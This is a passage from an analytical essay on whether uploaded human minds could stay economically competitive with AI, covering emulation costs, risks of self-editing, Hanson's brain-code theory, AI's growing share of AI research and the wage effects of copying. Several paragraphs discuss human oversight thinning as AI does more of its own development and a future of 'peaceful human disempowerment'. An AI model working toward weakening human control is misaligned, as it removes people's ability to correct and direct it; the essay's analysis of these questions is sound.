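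Shulman expects most of the software changes to leave the copies cognitively impaired or mentally ill, but occasionally one would succeed. Some of the successful changes would work only for one person's brain. Even so, the method has a great advantage over experiments on living people because the original stays unharmed and can try again.

The biggest practical problem with this approach is cost. At $11,000 to $55,000 per hour of experience, testing 1,000 copies for one week each would cost roughly $1.8 billion to $9.2 billion. Running them all at once would take 20 million H100s, half the world's forecast supply for the end of the year.

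Harms that develop slowly would be even harder to find. Sotala recommends intensive tests over an extended period, but if an edit caused paranoia after ten years, a copy running at five times human speed would take two years to show it. Edits that are harmless on their own might also be harmful together. Twenty possible edits make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, far too many to test on whole minds.

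An upload might also damage its ability to judge its edits. Sotala gives the example of an upload that is distressed because its friends are dying. It removes the distress by giving itself the delusion that they are still alive, and afterwards it sees nothing to fix. This is a form of wireheading, in which a mind alters itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. A series of smaller edits might each make an upload slightly more satisfied with its work, until it stopped noticing mistakes.

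One safeguard would be to let the unmodified original judge each modified copy. This works well for a single edit, but after fifty rounds of improvement the original might no longer understand what its successor was doing. If each version judged only the next, small shifts in values could add up without any judge objecting. Sotala also mentions proving mathematically that a change preserves a mind's goals, but that would require an exact statement of the goals, which nobody could simply read out of a brain.

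If uploads are conscious, the test copies are conscious too, and a method that leaves most of them impaired or mentally ill is an experiment on people. The original could agree to it beforehand, but the copy would wake up ill and might not want to be deleted. According to Shulman, some people might see replacing an upload with a copy from the night before as no worse than forgetting a night out. That comparison is reasonable for a test that lasts an evening. After a ten-year test, deletion would erase ten years of the copy's own life, so the tests most likely to reveal slow harms are also the hardest to justify.

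Competition would make these safeguards harder to maintain. Shulman warns that if a change raised both productivity and the risk of insanity, uploads living close to subsistence might have to adopt it anyway.

### How far AI redesigns itself now

Developers of de novo AI also change systems they don't fully understand, but their job is easier. They choose a score, and training adjusts the network's numbers in whatever way improves that score. If the result is bad, they return to an earlier version or train a new one. They may want to keep some of the old model's abilities and behaviour, but the new model doesn't have to be the same individual.

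AI systems now do a large share of this work, mostly by writing software, running experiments and evaluating results, which helps their developers build the next model. This isn't much like Moravec's picture of minds that reconfigure themselves for each task. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* explains that self-improvement doesn't have to mean that a model changes its own code or internal numbers. One Google system, AlphaEvolve, made a calculation used in training the company's Gemini models 23 percent faster, but this shortened the whole training run by only about 1 percent, as Amdahl's law predicts if the calculation took up about a twentieth of the training time.

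Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's software in May 2026. In a standard test, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without breaking the program. By April, the best version of Claude made it about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Claude was much weaker at choosing goals.

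Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the work of the company's AI agents at 3.1 working days for every day a human researcher works. But people still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

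The effect of all this on the pace of progress is less certain. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant overall speed-up in the company's AI research. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote over 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed human work. It also reports that an internal index of Gemini's abilities had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

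Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that by the end of November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting self-improvement with the recent leap in its models' abilities. The situation may have changed in the intervening weeks, or he may have been more optimistic than the report. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a 2026 assessment by the think tank IFP, similarly finds good evidence of progress towards automated AI research but less understanding of how much it will accelerate AI.

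AI doesn't yet redesign itself without people. It is still far ahead of uploads in this respect, because its developers have a working method for making each version better than the last, and AI's share of that work grows every few months.

### Keeping a human core

Engineers could in principle apply the same method to an upload. They would choose a score for its work and let a program adjust its synapses until the score improved. Nobody would need to understand the brain, but nothing would protect the upload's memories or its affection for its children unless the score included them. A safer version would subtract a penalty for change:

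score = productivity − λ × change from the original mind

The number λ sets how much the upload cares about staying as it is. If λ is very large, the program changes almost nothing and the upload keeps its handicap, whereas if λ is close to zero, the upload may become competitive but retain little of the original person. Choosing how to measure change would also mean choosing a theory of identity.

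The forum post *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* proposes that minds close to emulations would quickly choose to become something else. That would be likely if uploads had to live on their wages and could edit themselves easily. An upload with savings, or one that valued its old self highly, could choose a larger λ and accept being slower and poorer.

A middle course would be to leave the person's memories, values and personality alone and add abilities from outside. The upload would remain a human core that decided what it wanted, while AI modules did most of the calculation, research and writing. It could disconnect a module it didn't like, unless it had come to depend on that module.

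Researchers at AI companies already work in roughly this way, choosing the problems while agents do much of the rest. This is good evidence that the arrangement can be productive. But it also weakens the case for using uploads, because a living person can direct the same agents for about $200 an hour, without renting the 20,000 chips an upload needs to run.

An upload could save money by running only when it had a decision to make. At $55,000 an hour, one minute of thought in each hour would cost about $920, plus the cost of moving more than a petabyte of its state on and off the chips each time. To be worth the price, it would have to offer something a living manager couldn't, such as faster decisions or the same trusted judgement in many places at once. Closer connections to its modules might also help, but the more directly a module fed into the upload's thoughts, the more its makers would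 need to understand the brain, and the more the module would change how the person thought.

The core also has to understand enough to make real decisions. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for reasons they can't understand, and they realise they have no idea what they've been doing. An upload whose modules worked thousands of times faster than its core could think would face this problem constantly. The core might keep final authority but do little more than approve what the modules proposed.

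AI is also getting better at choosing what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had gone wrong, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the two choices. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 beat it 64 percent of the time. The test favoured Claude, because it included only moments when the human choice could have been better. But if modules come to choose better than the core in general, an upload that keeps the final say will make worse decisions than its competitors, while one that gives it up will have handed its innermost thinking to AIs, as Moravec predicted, even though every synapse of the original person is still running.

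## The case that human minds would stay competitive

Moravec expected uploads to end up buying their ways of thinking from AIs because the AIs would think better. Hanson has doubted this since 1994. In his view, a human brain holds the results of an enormously long search for useful ways to think, and programmers may take a very long time to match those results. Until they do, a mind that keeps the brain's organisation could earn a living.

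### If AI is hard

Hanson's original forecast depended on designing intelligence from scratch being extremely hard. Computers as powerful as a brain might then exist long before anyone could program them to think like a person. After nine years in AI research, he thought this quite likely.

The condition doesn't require AI to be useless. Programs could beat people at many specific tasks, and people could surround themselves with software assistants and databases. What matters is how much all this equipment could produce without a human brain in the middle of it. Hanson mentions a simple economic model that makes the idea precise:

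output = L^a × K^(1−a)

Here L is human labour, K is machines, software and other capital, and a measures how much production depends on people. If a is 0.6, halving human labour cuts output by 34 percent. If AI brought a down to 0.05, the same halving would cut output by only about 3 percent. "AI is hard" means a stays high even as the machines improve.

In that world, an upload would be valuable immediately because it would supply the one thing the machines lacked. Hanson thought that uploads could write novels or do mathematics even with crude artificial eyes and fingers. With better bodies, they could do most other jobs, including those that involve handling physical objects, which brains are unusually good at.

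Hanson also said this period would end when either human-level AI became available at a competitive hardware cost, or people learned enough about the brain's organisation to modify it substantially, for example by merging copies or splitting off part of a mind. So even on his account, minds like ours wouldn't stay competitive forever. He added that the period might still feel long to fast uploads. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would experience 10,000 years in ten calendar years, though at the fivefold limit estimated for today's chips it would experience only 50.

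The condition looks much less plausible now than in 1994, since AI already does a great deal of skilled work. But Hanson later developed an argument that requires only that brains remain the cheapest way to do some kinds of thinking, even if other things can think too.

### Why brain code might last longer

Hanson, in *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, treats brains and computer programs as two kinds of code. Once brains can run on computers, someone who needs a job done can choose either kind, and will choose whichever does it more cheaply.

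His theory uses two ideas from software engineering. Abstraction means replacing many similar pieces of code with one more general piece. If a company has ten programs that each calculate sales tax in their own way, its programmers could write one calculation for all ten to use. Modularity means limiting how much the parts of a system depend on each other, so that a change to the sales tax rules doesn't require rewriting the payroll program.

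Programmers have plenty of computer memory but limited time. When they need something new, they usually write a separate piece of code from scratch and connect it to the rest as loosely as they can. The result is modular but not very well organised. Evolution had less hardware to spare, because brain tissue takes up space and burns a lot of energy. Since it never separated software from hardware, it could add an ability only by growing more tissue, losing an old ability or finding a more compact way to do what the brain already did. Hanson thinks that this pressure, over a very long time, produced code that is hard to take apart but extremely well integrated.

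Hanson also believes that such code ages more slowly. Programs "rot" as each change to suit new conditions makes the next change harder, until programmers give up and write a replacement. Hanson sees little sign of rot in the ancient brain systems that people learn with. But what each person learns does seem to rot, because people become less mentally flexible with age. In 1994 he suggested that an upload might reach some limit after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, and that people might have to rely on backups from before that point.

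Rafal Smigrodzki, a member of the Extropians' mailing list, objected in 2016 that brains would be much easier to renew than old software. He argued that brains are modular and organise themselves from a few principles, so an upload could clear out the clutter and keep its important memories. His evidence was that brain implants can move a limb while bypassing the spinal cord and several parts of the brain. Hanson (2016) replied in *Critical take on The Age of Em* that this one example doesn't show that brains are more modular than ordinary software, and that attempts to rejuvenate old programs have had limited success.

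Hanson seems right about the implants, which detect an intention to move but reveal little about how the brain formed it. But his answer also weakens the case that uploads could compete. If engineers can't untangle a brain well enough to renew it, they probably can't improve it much either, and it will have to compete against AIs that improve every year.

Hanson uses these differences to predict which jobs each kind of code would win. Artificial code should do best on small, self-contained tasks, on problems that change quickly, and wherever a lot of precise information has to travel further than the width of a brain. Brains should keep broad, stable jobs that are closely connected to many others. In a hospital, for instance, software might schedule the operating theatres while a human mind decided whether to open a new department, which affects staffing, money, local politics and the hospital's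 reputation. Each kind of code also fits more easily with its own kind, so a brain will probably have an advantage at a task if brains already do the jobs connected to it.

### An 80 percent estimate

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds an argument from the history of technology. Some new technologies almost completely replace old ones, as air conditioning has in large buildings in hot, rich countries. Others don't, which is why people still walk, wear wool and build with wood. He thinks the outcome depends on how large the new technology's average advantage is compared with how much that advantage varies between uses.

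A bell curve shows how this works. Suppose the advantage of AI over uploads varies across jobs with an average of μ and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of σ. Uploads keep the jobs in which the advantage is below zero:

share of jobs that uploads keep = Φ(−μ/σ)

Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Uploads keep about 16 percent of jobs if the average advantage is one standard deviation, about 2 percent if it is two, and about 0.1 percent if it is three.

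Hanson expects the relative performance of brains and programs to differ widely from job to job, because "all mental work" covers a huge range of jobs and both brains and programs vary a lot. Computer hardware could still give AI a large advantage over living people in nearly every job, since it keeps improving and neurons don't. But uploads would run on the same hardware, so in his view they wouldn't have that disadvantage and might win back jobs that living people had recently lost to computers.

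This made him much more confident in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a world of emulations, which he calls "ems". In the book he gave at least a 5 percent chance that his analysis would usefully describe the future, but he later raised this to 80 percent and offered to bet at even odds. He claims that within D doublings of the economy after emulations become as cheap as the median human worker, they will earn more than X percent of world income, and that the book will be a useful guide to that period. He didn't give values for X or D, so it's unclear exactly what he is 80 percent sure of, though he thought the book would still be relevant if emulations earned only 10 percent of world income.

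The weak point in this argument is the assumption that uploads and AIs would compete on equal terms because they use the same hardware. Even if the chips were identical, an upload would need between 200 and 2,500 times as many as an AI, on the estimates discussed earlier. If the average gap is 1,000 times and one standard deviation between jobs is a factor of ten, the AI's average advantage is three standard deviations, which leaves uploads with about 0.1 percent of jobs. For uploads to keep 16 percent, one standard deviation would have to be a factor of 1,000.

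Hanson acknowledges that artificial code has an advantage on small, simple problems when running costs matter more than the cost of writing the code. The same trade-off can be calculated for larger problems. Suppose an AI costs $1 billion to develop and does some kind of work as well as an upload. If the upload costs $55,000 an hour and the AI less than $50, the AI pays for itself after about 18,000 hours, or a year's work for nine full-time workers. But in the cheapest estimate, an hour of emulated thought costs about $41. Running costs would then be roughly equal, and nobody would spend $1 billion to replace a mind that already existed. So Hanson could well be right about which code is better organised, but his theory might still apply only if emulations become extremely cheap.

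### What Hanson has bet

Hanson has also put money on emulations arriving first. He and Joshua Fox made an even-odds bet, with $3,000 invested in index funds as the stake. The bet ends when human-level machine intelligences control more computing power than living people do, counting brains as computers. Hanson wins if most of that machine computing power belongs to minds closely based on human brains.

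Hanson also has a bet with Matthew Barnett, who studies the economics of AI. In *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, Barnett asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the result. In October 2024, the 71 people who had answered gave Hanson a 3 percent chance of winning. Later forecasts give little reason to raise that figure. The median forecast on Metaculus puts the first general AI system in November 2030, while Schons's optimistic schedule puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s.

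Hanson has misjudged AI's progress before. He bet that the GPT series of language models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, and Metaculus forecasters gave him a 1 percent chance of winning.

Losing the bet with Barnett wouldn't refute the theory of brain code, because the bet is about which kind of mind comes first. Emulations could arrive after AIs and still find work, but they would never have the market to themselves, and they would have to win jobs from AIs that already did them.

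### Trained networks are a third kind of code

Hanson used the term artificial code mostly for programs that people had written. He mentioned that statistical analysis of large datasets produced "a few parts" of it. That small category has since grown to include the systems that uploads would compete with, and his description of artificial code doesn't fit them well.

| | Brain | Hand-written program | Large trained network |
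|---|---|---|---|
| How it came about | Evolution, then a lifetime of learning | Programmers wrote it | Training on huge amounts of data |
| Parts that work on their own | Few | Many | Few |
| Memory and processing | Mixed together | Separate | Mixed together |
| Effect of slight random damage | Usually small | Often fatal | Usually small |
| Copying | Not yet possible | Easy | Easy |

In most of these respects a trained network is closer to a brain than to a payroll program, which is what we should expect from Hanson's own explanation. He thinks brains became well integrated because evolution had to fit more and more abilities into limited space. Training puts a network under similar pressure. The network has to store what it learns from an enormous amount of text in a fixed set of numbers, and a general rule takes up less room than a million separate examples.

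Hanson's reason for betting with Fox also turns out to favour AI. He argued that complicated systems such as cities, languages and legal codes have adapted to each other in great detail, so it rarely makes sense to rebuild one from scratch. The human mind is similar, and the world economy has adapted to its quirks. He therefore expected new minds to do best if they could inherit most of that detail. In 1994 the only obvious way to do this was to copy a brain. Language models can learn much of it without a brain scan, because human writing contains the languages, laws and office habits that the economy depends on.

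Much of what a good manager or nurse knows is never written down, so AI systems trained on human writing don't inherit it, whereas an upload would keep it. This is probably the best remaining version of Hanson's argument. But it gets weaker as AI systems do more jobs themselves, because their developers can then train them on records of the work as well as on what people wrote about it.

Hanson also dismissed the idea that one research team would discover a few key insights and suddenly build a machine that could do nearly everything. He expected society to slowly accumulate many specific tools and abilities. So far he has been right that no single team would take over, since several companies have comparable models. But the same model can write software, answer legal questions and give medical advice, unlike the specific tools he expected. That makes it less likely that there will be a large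 class of jobs that uploads can do and AI can't.

### Whether AI-written software ages fastest

Hanson suggested a test of his theory. If brains write better-integrated code than software that did not evolve could, then code written by software should be the worst integrated of all. He called such code "code-cubed" and predicted that it would be more modular than human-written code, less well organised and quicker to rot. If so, people who want a program to last should have a person write it.

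He was clearly right about older kinds of generated code. A programmer commenting on his essay gave the example of code that a tool produces from the layout of a database. When the layout changes, programmers rarely edit that code. They throw it away and run the tool again.

By 2026, AI systems were writing a large share of all new software, and some engineers described the results in nearly the same terms. Willison (2026) quotes the engineer Charity Majors, who wrote that lines of code had gone from being treasured and carefully maintained to "disposable and regenerable". James Shore, another engineer whom Willison quotes, worked out what happens if this code is no easier to look after:

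total upkeep = amount of code × upkeep per line

A team that writes twice as much code with the same upkeep per line doubles its maintenance work. If the code is also twice as hard to maintain, the work quadruples. A team that triples its output has to cut the upkeep per line to a third to keep its total maintenance work the same.

Hanson expects refactoring of old, tangled software to have limited success, but some cases suggest otherwise. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports that engineers at a retreat on the future of software development picked modernising old systems as the clearest way for AI to create value soon. In another instalment, Fowler describes how the programmer Ian Johnson restructured an old, tangled program that had no automated tests. The work took about three months and 258 sets of changes, and an AI agent now works reliably on the result.

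In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes a complete rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. The old version had about 535,000 lines of code. One engineer supervising Claude finished the rewrite in 11 days, or nearly 50,000 lines a day.

The new version of Bun is only a few months old, so it's too early to tell from it how AI-written code ages. But slow ageing is worth much less if a rewrite takes 11 days. In Hanson's theory, brains have an advantage because rotten software is expensive to replace. A company that can replace a program every year has little reason to pay more for one that would last twenty years.

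The remaining work is checking that the new program works correctly. The engineers at the retreat concluded that verification had replaced writing code as the bottleneck. A port is one of the easier cases because people can compare the new program with the old one, which they can't do when a program does something new. If human minds were much better than AI at judging whether a complicated system does what people want, Hanson's division of labour would survive in a narrower form, with human minds checking the code that AIs write.

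Hanson still thinks software rots. In the podcast interview *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), he says that refactoring only delays the end and that people usually throw large systems away. He also compares software with companies. Half of the firms in the S&P 500 share index weren't in it 20 years earlier, and he thinks replacing old firms keeps the economy healthy. By the same reasoning, AI developers who replace their models every few months may be better off than anyone who depends on a single, very old design.

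### Where Hanson stands in 2026

In a 2026 interview with Info-Tech Research Group, Robin Hanson still gives emulation a "substantial chance" of being the first human-level AI, but he now fears that the world his book describes will come later than he had hoped. He thinks the delay will come from a modern culture that has stopped adapting well and a falling population that will slow innovation, perhaps for a long time, rather than from AI. He also accepts that AI will eventually run the world, but he counts emulations as a kind of AI, so he isn't conceding that human minds will lose.

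He expects the present AI boom to fade as earlier ones did. Such booms have come about every 30 years, he says, and each time some people thought machines were about to take over everything. He predicts that the software industry will triple, with AI companies taking about a fifth of the revenue, and that most people's jobs outside software will be safe. Overcoming Bias' *When AI Day of Reckoning?* gives a similar estimate of two- to threefold growth in software over a decade, and about $1 trillion a year for AI from all industries.

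If he is right about the boom, AI might still prove hard, and emulation would have decades to catch up. He takes this view of the boom because the dramatic gains he has heard about are in software and neighbouring fields such as mathematics, where the rules are well defined. Work that depends on judgement under uncertainty, such as diagnosing patients and forecasting events, provides a way to check his reasoning. Living people already do this work with and without AI, so it also shows how much a human mind adds when it works with a machine.

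### What chess teams could and couldn't do

Chess was the first field in which people tried to stay competitive by teaming up with computers. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. The next year Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in Spain in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the computer-assisted match ended 3–3. The computers did the calculating for both players, so his own skill at it no longer gave him an edge.

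In 2005 an online chess tournament let teams combine humans and computers however they liked. Several grandmasters entered with strong computers, but the winners were two American amateurs who ran three ordinary ones. They were skilled at deciding which positions each program should examine, and at noticing when the programs recommended different moves. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse method.

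This result didn't last in chess, though people often cite it as a model for human work in general. The programs improved until a person could rarely find a better move than theirs. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days to think, nearly every game now ends in a draw.

Even during the good years, the strongest chess players didn't always do best, because the useful skill was managing machines. Hanson expects something similar in software. He thinks most of today's engineers won't be able to manage a team of AIs, and that a few stars will earn most of the money. That would keep some human minds competitive, but far fewer than his theory of brain code might suggest.

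### What experiments on human-AI teams have found

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone that pools the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI, and the two together performed. The table gives the differences in performance, measured in standard deviations.

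| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Team compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI helped people a good deal, but on average the team did worse than its better member alone. The last two rows explain much of this. People who were better than the AI at a task tended to know when to ignore it, while those who were worse often overruled it when it was right or followed it when it was wrong.

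Results were better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, than when it was to choose between options, though far fewer experiments tested creative tasks. Very few experiments divided the job in advance to give the person and the AI the parts each did better. Teams organised that way might do much better, as the amateurs in the chess tournament did. But the experiments predate the strongest AI systems, and as AI overtakes people at more tasks, more tasks move into the last row of the table.

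In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked through a set of difficult written cases. Half of them could use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, as well as their usual references. Their median score was 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for the doctors without it. GPT-4 on its own scored 92 percent. The doctors who could use it gained almost nothing from it, partly because many of them used it like a search engine.

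*Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), from Microsoft AI, reports a newer comparison between doctors and an AI system. Both worked through simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time, while general doctors with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. Specialists would probably do better than generalists on the hard cases, and the simulation leaves out what doctors learn from seeing and touching a patient. But the work takes more than applying well-defined rules, so the result counts against Hanson's view that AI's large gains are confined to fields like software.

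Microsoft AI didn't test whether a doctor could improve the AI's answers, but arithmetic shows how difficult it would be. The AI gets 17 out of 100 of the hard cases wrong. Suppose a doctor reviews every answer and corrects half of the mistakes, a gain of about eight cases. If the doctor also overturns more than about 10 percent of the 83 correct answers, the review does more harm than good. As the AI improves, there are fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers that a doctor could wrongly overturn.

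People and AI systems are more closely matched at forecasting. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from Astral Codex Ten, compares the two on Metaculus. In May 2026 the best model was approaching the combined forecast of the site's users but was well behind its professional forecasters. Teams of AI systems have done better than single models. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, from December, compares ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the spring of 2025, the gap had been 20 points.

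A tie still leaves room for people to contribute, because two equally good forecasters make different mistakes. Averaging their forecasts cancels some of these. If both have a typical error of σ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

average squared error of the combined forecast = σ² × (1 + ρ)/2

With a correlation of 0.5, the combined forecast has 25 percent less squared error than either forecaster alone, but only if the two are about equally accurate. As the AI improves, the best combined forecast gives the person less weight. That weight reaches zero when the AI's typical error falls to ρ times the person's, or half the person's error if the correlation is 0.5. AI seems to have passed that point in chess but evidently hasn't in forecasting.

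Living people may keep their jobs for some time even as AI improves. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median person in every group expected AI to improve substantially by 2030, but expected the share of Americans who work or look for work to fall only slightly, by about as much as an ageing population alone would cause. People keep jobs for many reasons besides being the best at a task. The law may require a human signature, customers may want someone to hold responsible, and organisations change slowly.

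These reasons would be weaker for uploads. A patient who insists on a human doctor probably means a living one, and an emulation's signature might not satisfy a law that requires a human's. Where human judgement still improves on AI, living people can usually supply it far more cheaply than uploads can.

### Whether a unified consciousness would help

The British philosopher David Pearce gives a different reason to think human minds could stay competitive. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he argues that digital computers, however clever, will never have unified conscious minds. He expects people to become superintelligent while remaining biological, by rewriting their own genes with help from ordinary AI.

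Pearce's argument starts from the binding problem. When someone watches a red ball roll across a table, different groups of neurons respond to its colour, shape and movement, yet the person experiences a single object. Nobody knows how the brain does this. Pearce thinks a digital computer can't do it, because it works through separate steps that never combine into one experience. At best, he thinks, it might contain tiny, unconnected specks of consciousness. He would therefore reject Chalmers's argument for conscious uploads.

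He also thinks binding is useful. Some people with brain damage can see only one object at a time, and others see movement as a series of still images. Both conditions make ordinary life very difficult. A mind that bound nothing together would presumably be much worse off.

Pearce proposes that neurons briefly share a single quantum state, which would explain binding. Most physicists doubt this. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such states in the brain would break down within about a ten-trillionth of a second, while a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Pearce accepts that the states would be extremely brief but thinks they could still make up a conscious mind, and he has suggested an experiment to look for them.

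Even if Pearce is right about consciousness, it would help in economic competition only if it changed what a mind could do. The patients he mentions don't settle this, because their injuries damaged the brain's processing as well as their experience, and either loss could explain their difficulties. AI systems, which can already identify and track several objects in a scene, are a better test. If they do this without unified consciousness, as Pearce believes, these tasks don't require it.

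Other tasks may require consciousness. Pearce emphasises the exploration of consciousness, including states that no one has yet experienced. A machine without experiences could predict what people would say about a new drug or a new kind of sensation, but it would depend on someone conscious to try it first. Some customers might also pay more for a friend, nurse or artist who had feelings. They would have to take this on trust, since an AI without feelings could describe them just as convincingly.

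On Pearce's view, uploads would gain no advantage, because an emulation on a digital computer would lack a unified mind just as any other program would. Only living brains, and perhaps machines that worked in the same physical way, would have the advantage. If binding did make minds more capable, AI developers would have a strong reason to build such machines.

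## What losing the competition would mean for human minds

Moravec expected uploaded humans to lose out to AIs unless they changed themselves. Losing out could mean that human minds account for a smaller share of the world's population and wealth, earn lower wages, lose their power over what happens, or die out. Apart from extinction, each could happen without the others, and some would be much less bad than others.

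### Growing while falling behind

A group's share can shrink even while the group itself grows. Suppose two groups of minds start with a million members each, and one grows by 5 percent a year while the other grows by 4 percent. After t years:

slower group's share = 1 / (1 + (1.05/1.04)^t)

After 100 years, the slower group is about 50 times its original size but makes up 28 percent of the total. After 500 years, its share is under 1 percent, although it has grown every year and is more than 300 million times its original size.

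The slower group's share can fall without leaving any of its members worse off, but real populations run out of room. Suppose there is only enough energy and computing for 100 million minds. The two groups reach that limit in year 87, when the slower one has about 30 million members. If the faster group keeps outgrowing it at the same relative rate, the slower group must then shrink, and by year 500 it has about 830,000 members, fewer than it started with. Once resources run short, a falling share therefore harms the slower group unless some resources are reserved for it.

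Lower wages need not make people poorer, because people can also live on investments or public support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), however, describes a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. Delegating decisions to machines is not such a loss by itself, since people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the rules. The loss becomes permanent when they have no realistic way to regain their influence. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* calls a milder version "peaceful human disempowerment", in which humanity's share of wealth and authority falls without violence and people keep at least some of their rights.

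People disagree about whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad. In the comments on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, one reader argues that AIs could deserve to inherit the future just as human children do. The reply is that anyone prepared to value whoever wins might as well change their values to be happy with anything. That seems right, because approval that people adopt once they are losing is weak evidence that the outcome is good. But the interests of AIs could still matter.

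### What copying would do to wages

Human minds could do badly even without competition from AI. In his 1994 essay, Hanson argued that uploads would drive down each other's wages by copying themselves. He assumed that uploads would arrive before human-level AI.

He imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about whether there should be more of her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The copy would start without the original's job, spouse or possessions, so she asks whether its life would be worth living on what it could earn. If so, she agrees, perhaps even if the copy had to borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan out of its wages. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until pay falls to the least she would accept.

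Suppose there are three groups of upload lawyers, who would accept no less than $60, $30 and $12 for an hour's worth of work, and that running any of them costs $10. If contract law pays $100 at first, all three groups have a reason to make copies. As the copies push pay down, each group stops when pay drops below its minimum, so the $12 group carries on until pay is close to $12. By then most contract lawyers are copies from that group. Everyone who wanted more has had to find other work, even though there are more contract lawyers than ever.

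Even if most uploads refused to think this way, a few willing ones would be enough to lower pay, as long as they couldn't agree among themselves to keep it up. Pay in other professions would fall more slowly, because copies could train for any job that paid more than their minimum plus the cost of learning it. But the model applies only once emulation is cheap. On today's chips it would cost an estimated $55,000 an hour, which is too much to make copies worthwhile for contract law.

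### Which minds copying would favour

Hanson thought wages might stop falling when uploads decided that a copy's life wasn't worth living on such low pay, or when wages reached subsistence, the least an upload could keep running on. Few people today would work for subsistence wages, so if values stayed the same, wages would stop falling well above that level. But he expected values to change, because copying would select for the uploads who minded hardship least.

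Among ordinary people, this selection is slow. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group whose families averaged nine children for a century. Suppose one person in a thousand belonged to such a group, all the children kept their parents' ways, and the rest of the population stayed the same size. The group would become a majority after about five generations, or well over a hundred years. If one upload in a thousand was willing to copy itself, and those uploads doubled in number every month, they would be a majority in ten months. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable uploads who would accept a hard life, since those uploads would be the most likely to repay.

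Hanson expected selection among uploads to favour whatever brought the highest return in the long run. A lineage that copied itself recklessly would grow at first and then run out of money. Some leisure might survive if rested uploads worked better, but pleasures that didn't raise returns would disappear. Raising children would probably be one of them, because an adult copy could start work at once. Uploads would also come to fear death less, since a lineage could profit by making copies for risky ventures and switching off the ones that failed.

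Hanson pointed out that these uploads wouldn't think of themselves as badly off. They would have chosen many poorer copies over one rich one, much as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure. This is a fair answer to anyone who pities their poverty. But the copies would be content largely because selection had favoured minds content with very little, so their contentment would be weak evidence that their lives were good. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) similarly warns that consent is not a reliable safeguard if one unusually compliant mind can create an enormous exploited underclass by copying itself.

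Shulman considers uploads who wouldn't mind being deleted. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. A superorganism could run every short job on a fresh copy of a rested member and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For longer jobs, the group could save new versions of a copy as it learned what it needed to know. An upload that wanted to go on living would try to escape this treatment.

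Once competition had pushed wages down to the cost of computing, a superorganism with even a modest advantage could outbid uploads who lived on their wages. It could also trust its members more than a company can trust its staff. Its members would all start with the same loyalties, and the group could delete them before experience changed those loyalties.

Few people would volunteer for this, but it wouldn't take many. Some people care more about a cause than about their own survival, and others would think they survived as long as a close copy did. Shulman adds that even an upload who cared only about its own future selves would have a reason to move toward these attitudes. If it was about to split into two copies and cared equally about both, it would want each to care about the other as much as about itself.

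The argument is weaker for work that depends on long experience, because deleting a worker also deletes whatever it has learned since its last saved state. It also assumes that the law lets a group delete its members. But if Hanson and Shulman are even roughly right, human minds could change enormously even if no AI competed with them and nobody redesigned them. Nearly all uploads might descend from the few people who cared least about comfort, children and staying alive, even if every upload kept the brain's organisation.

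### Coordination as a remedy

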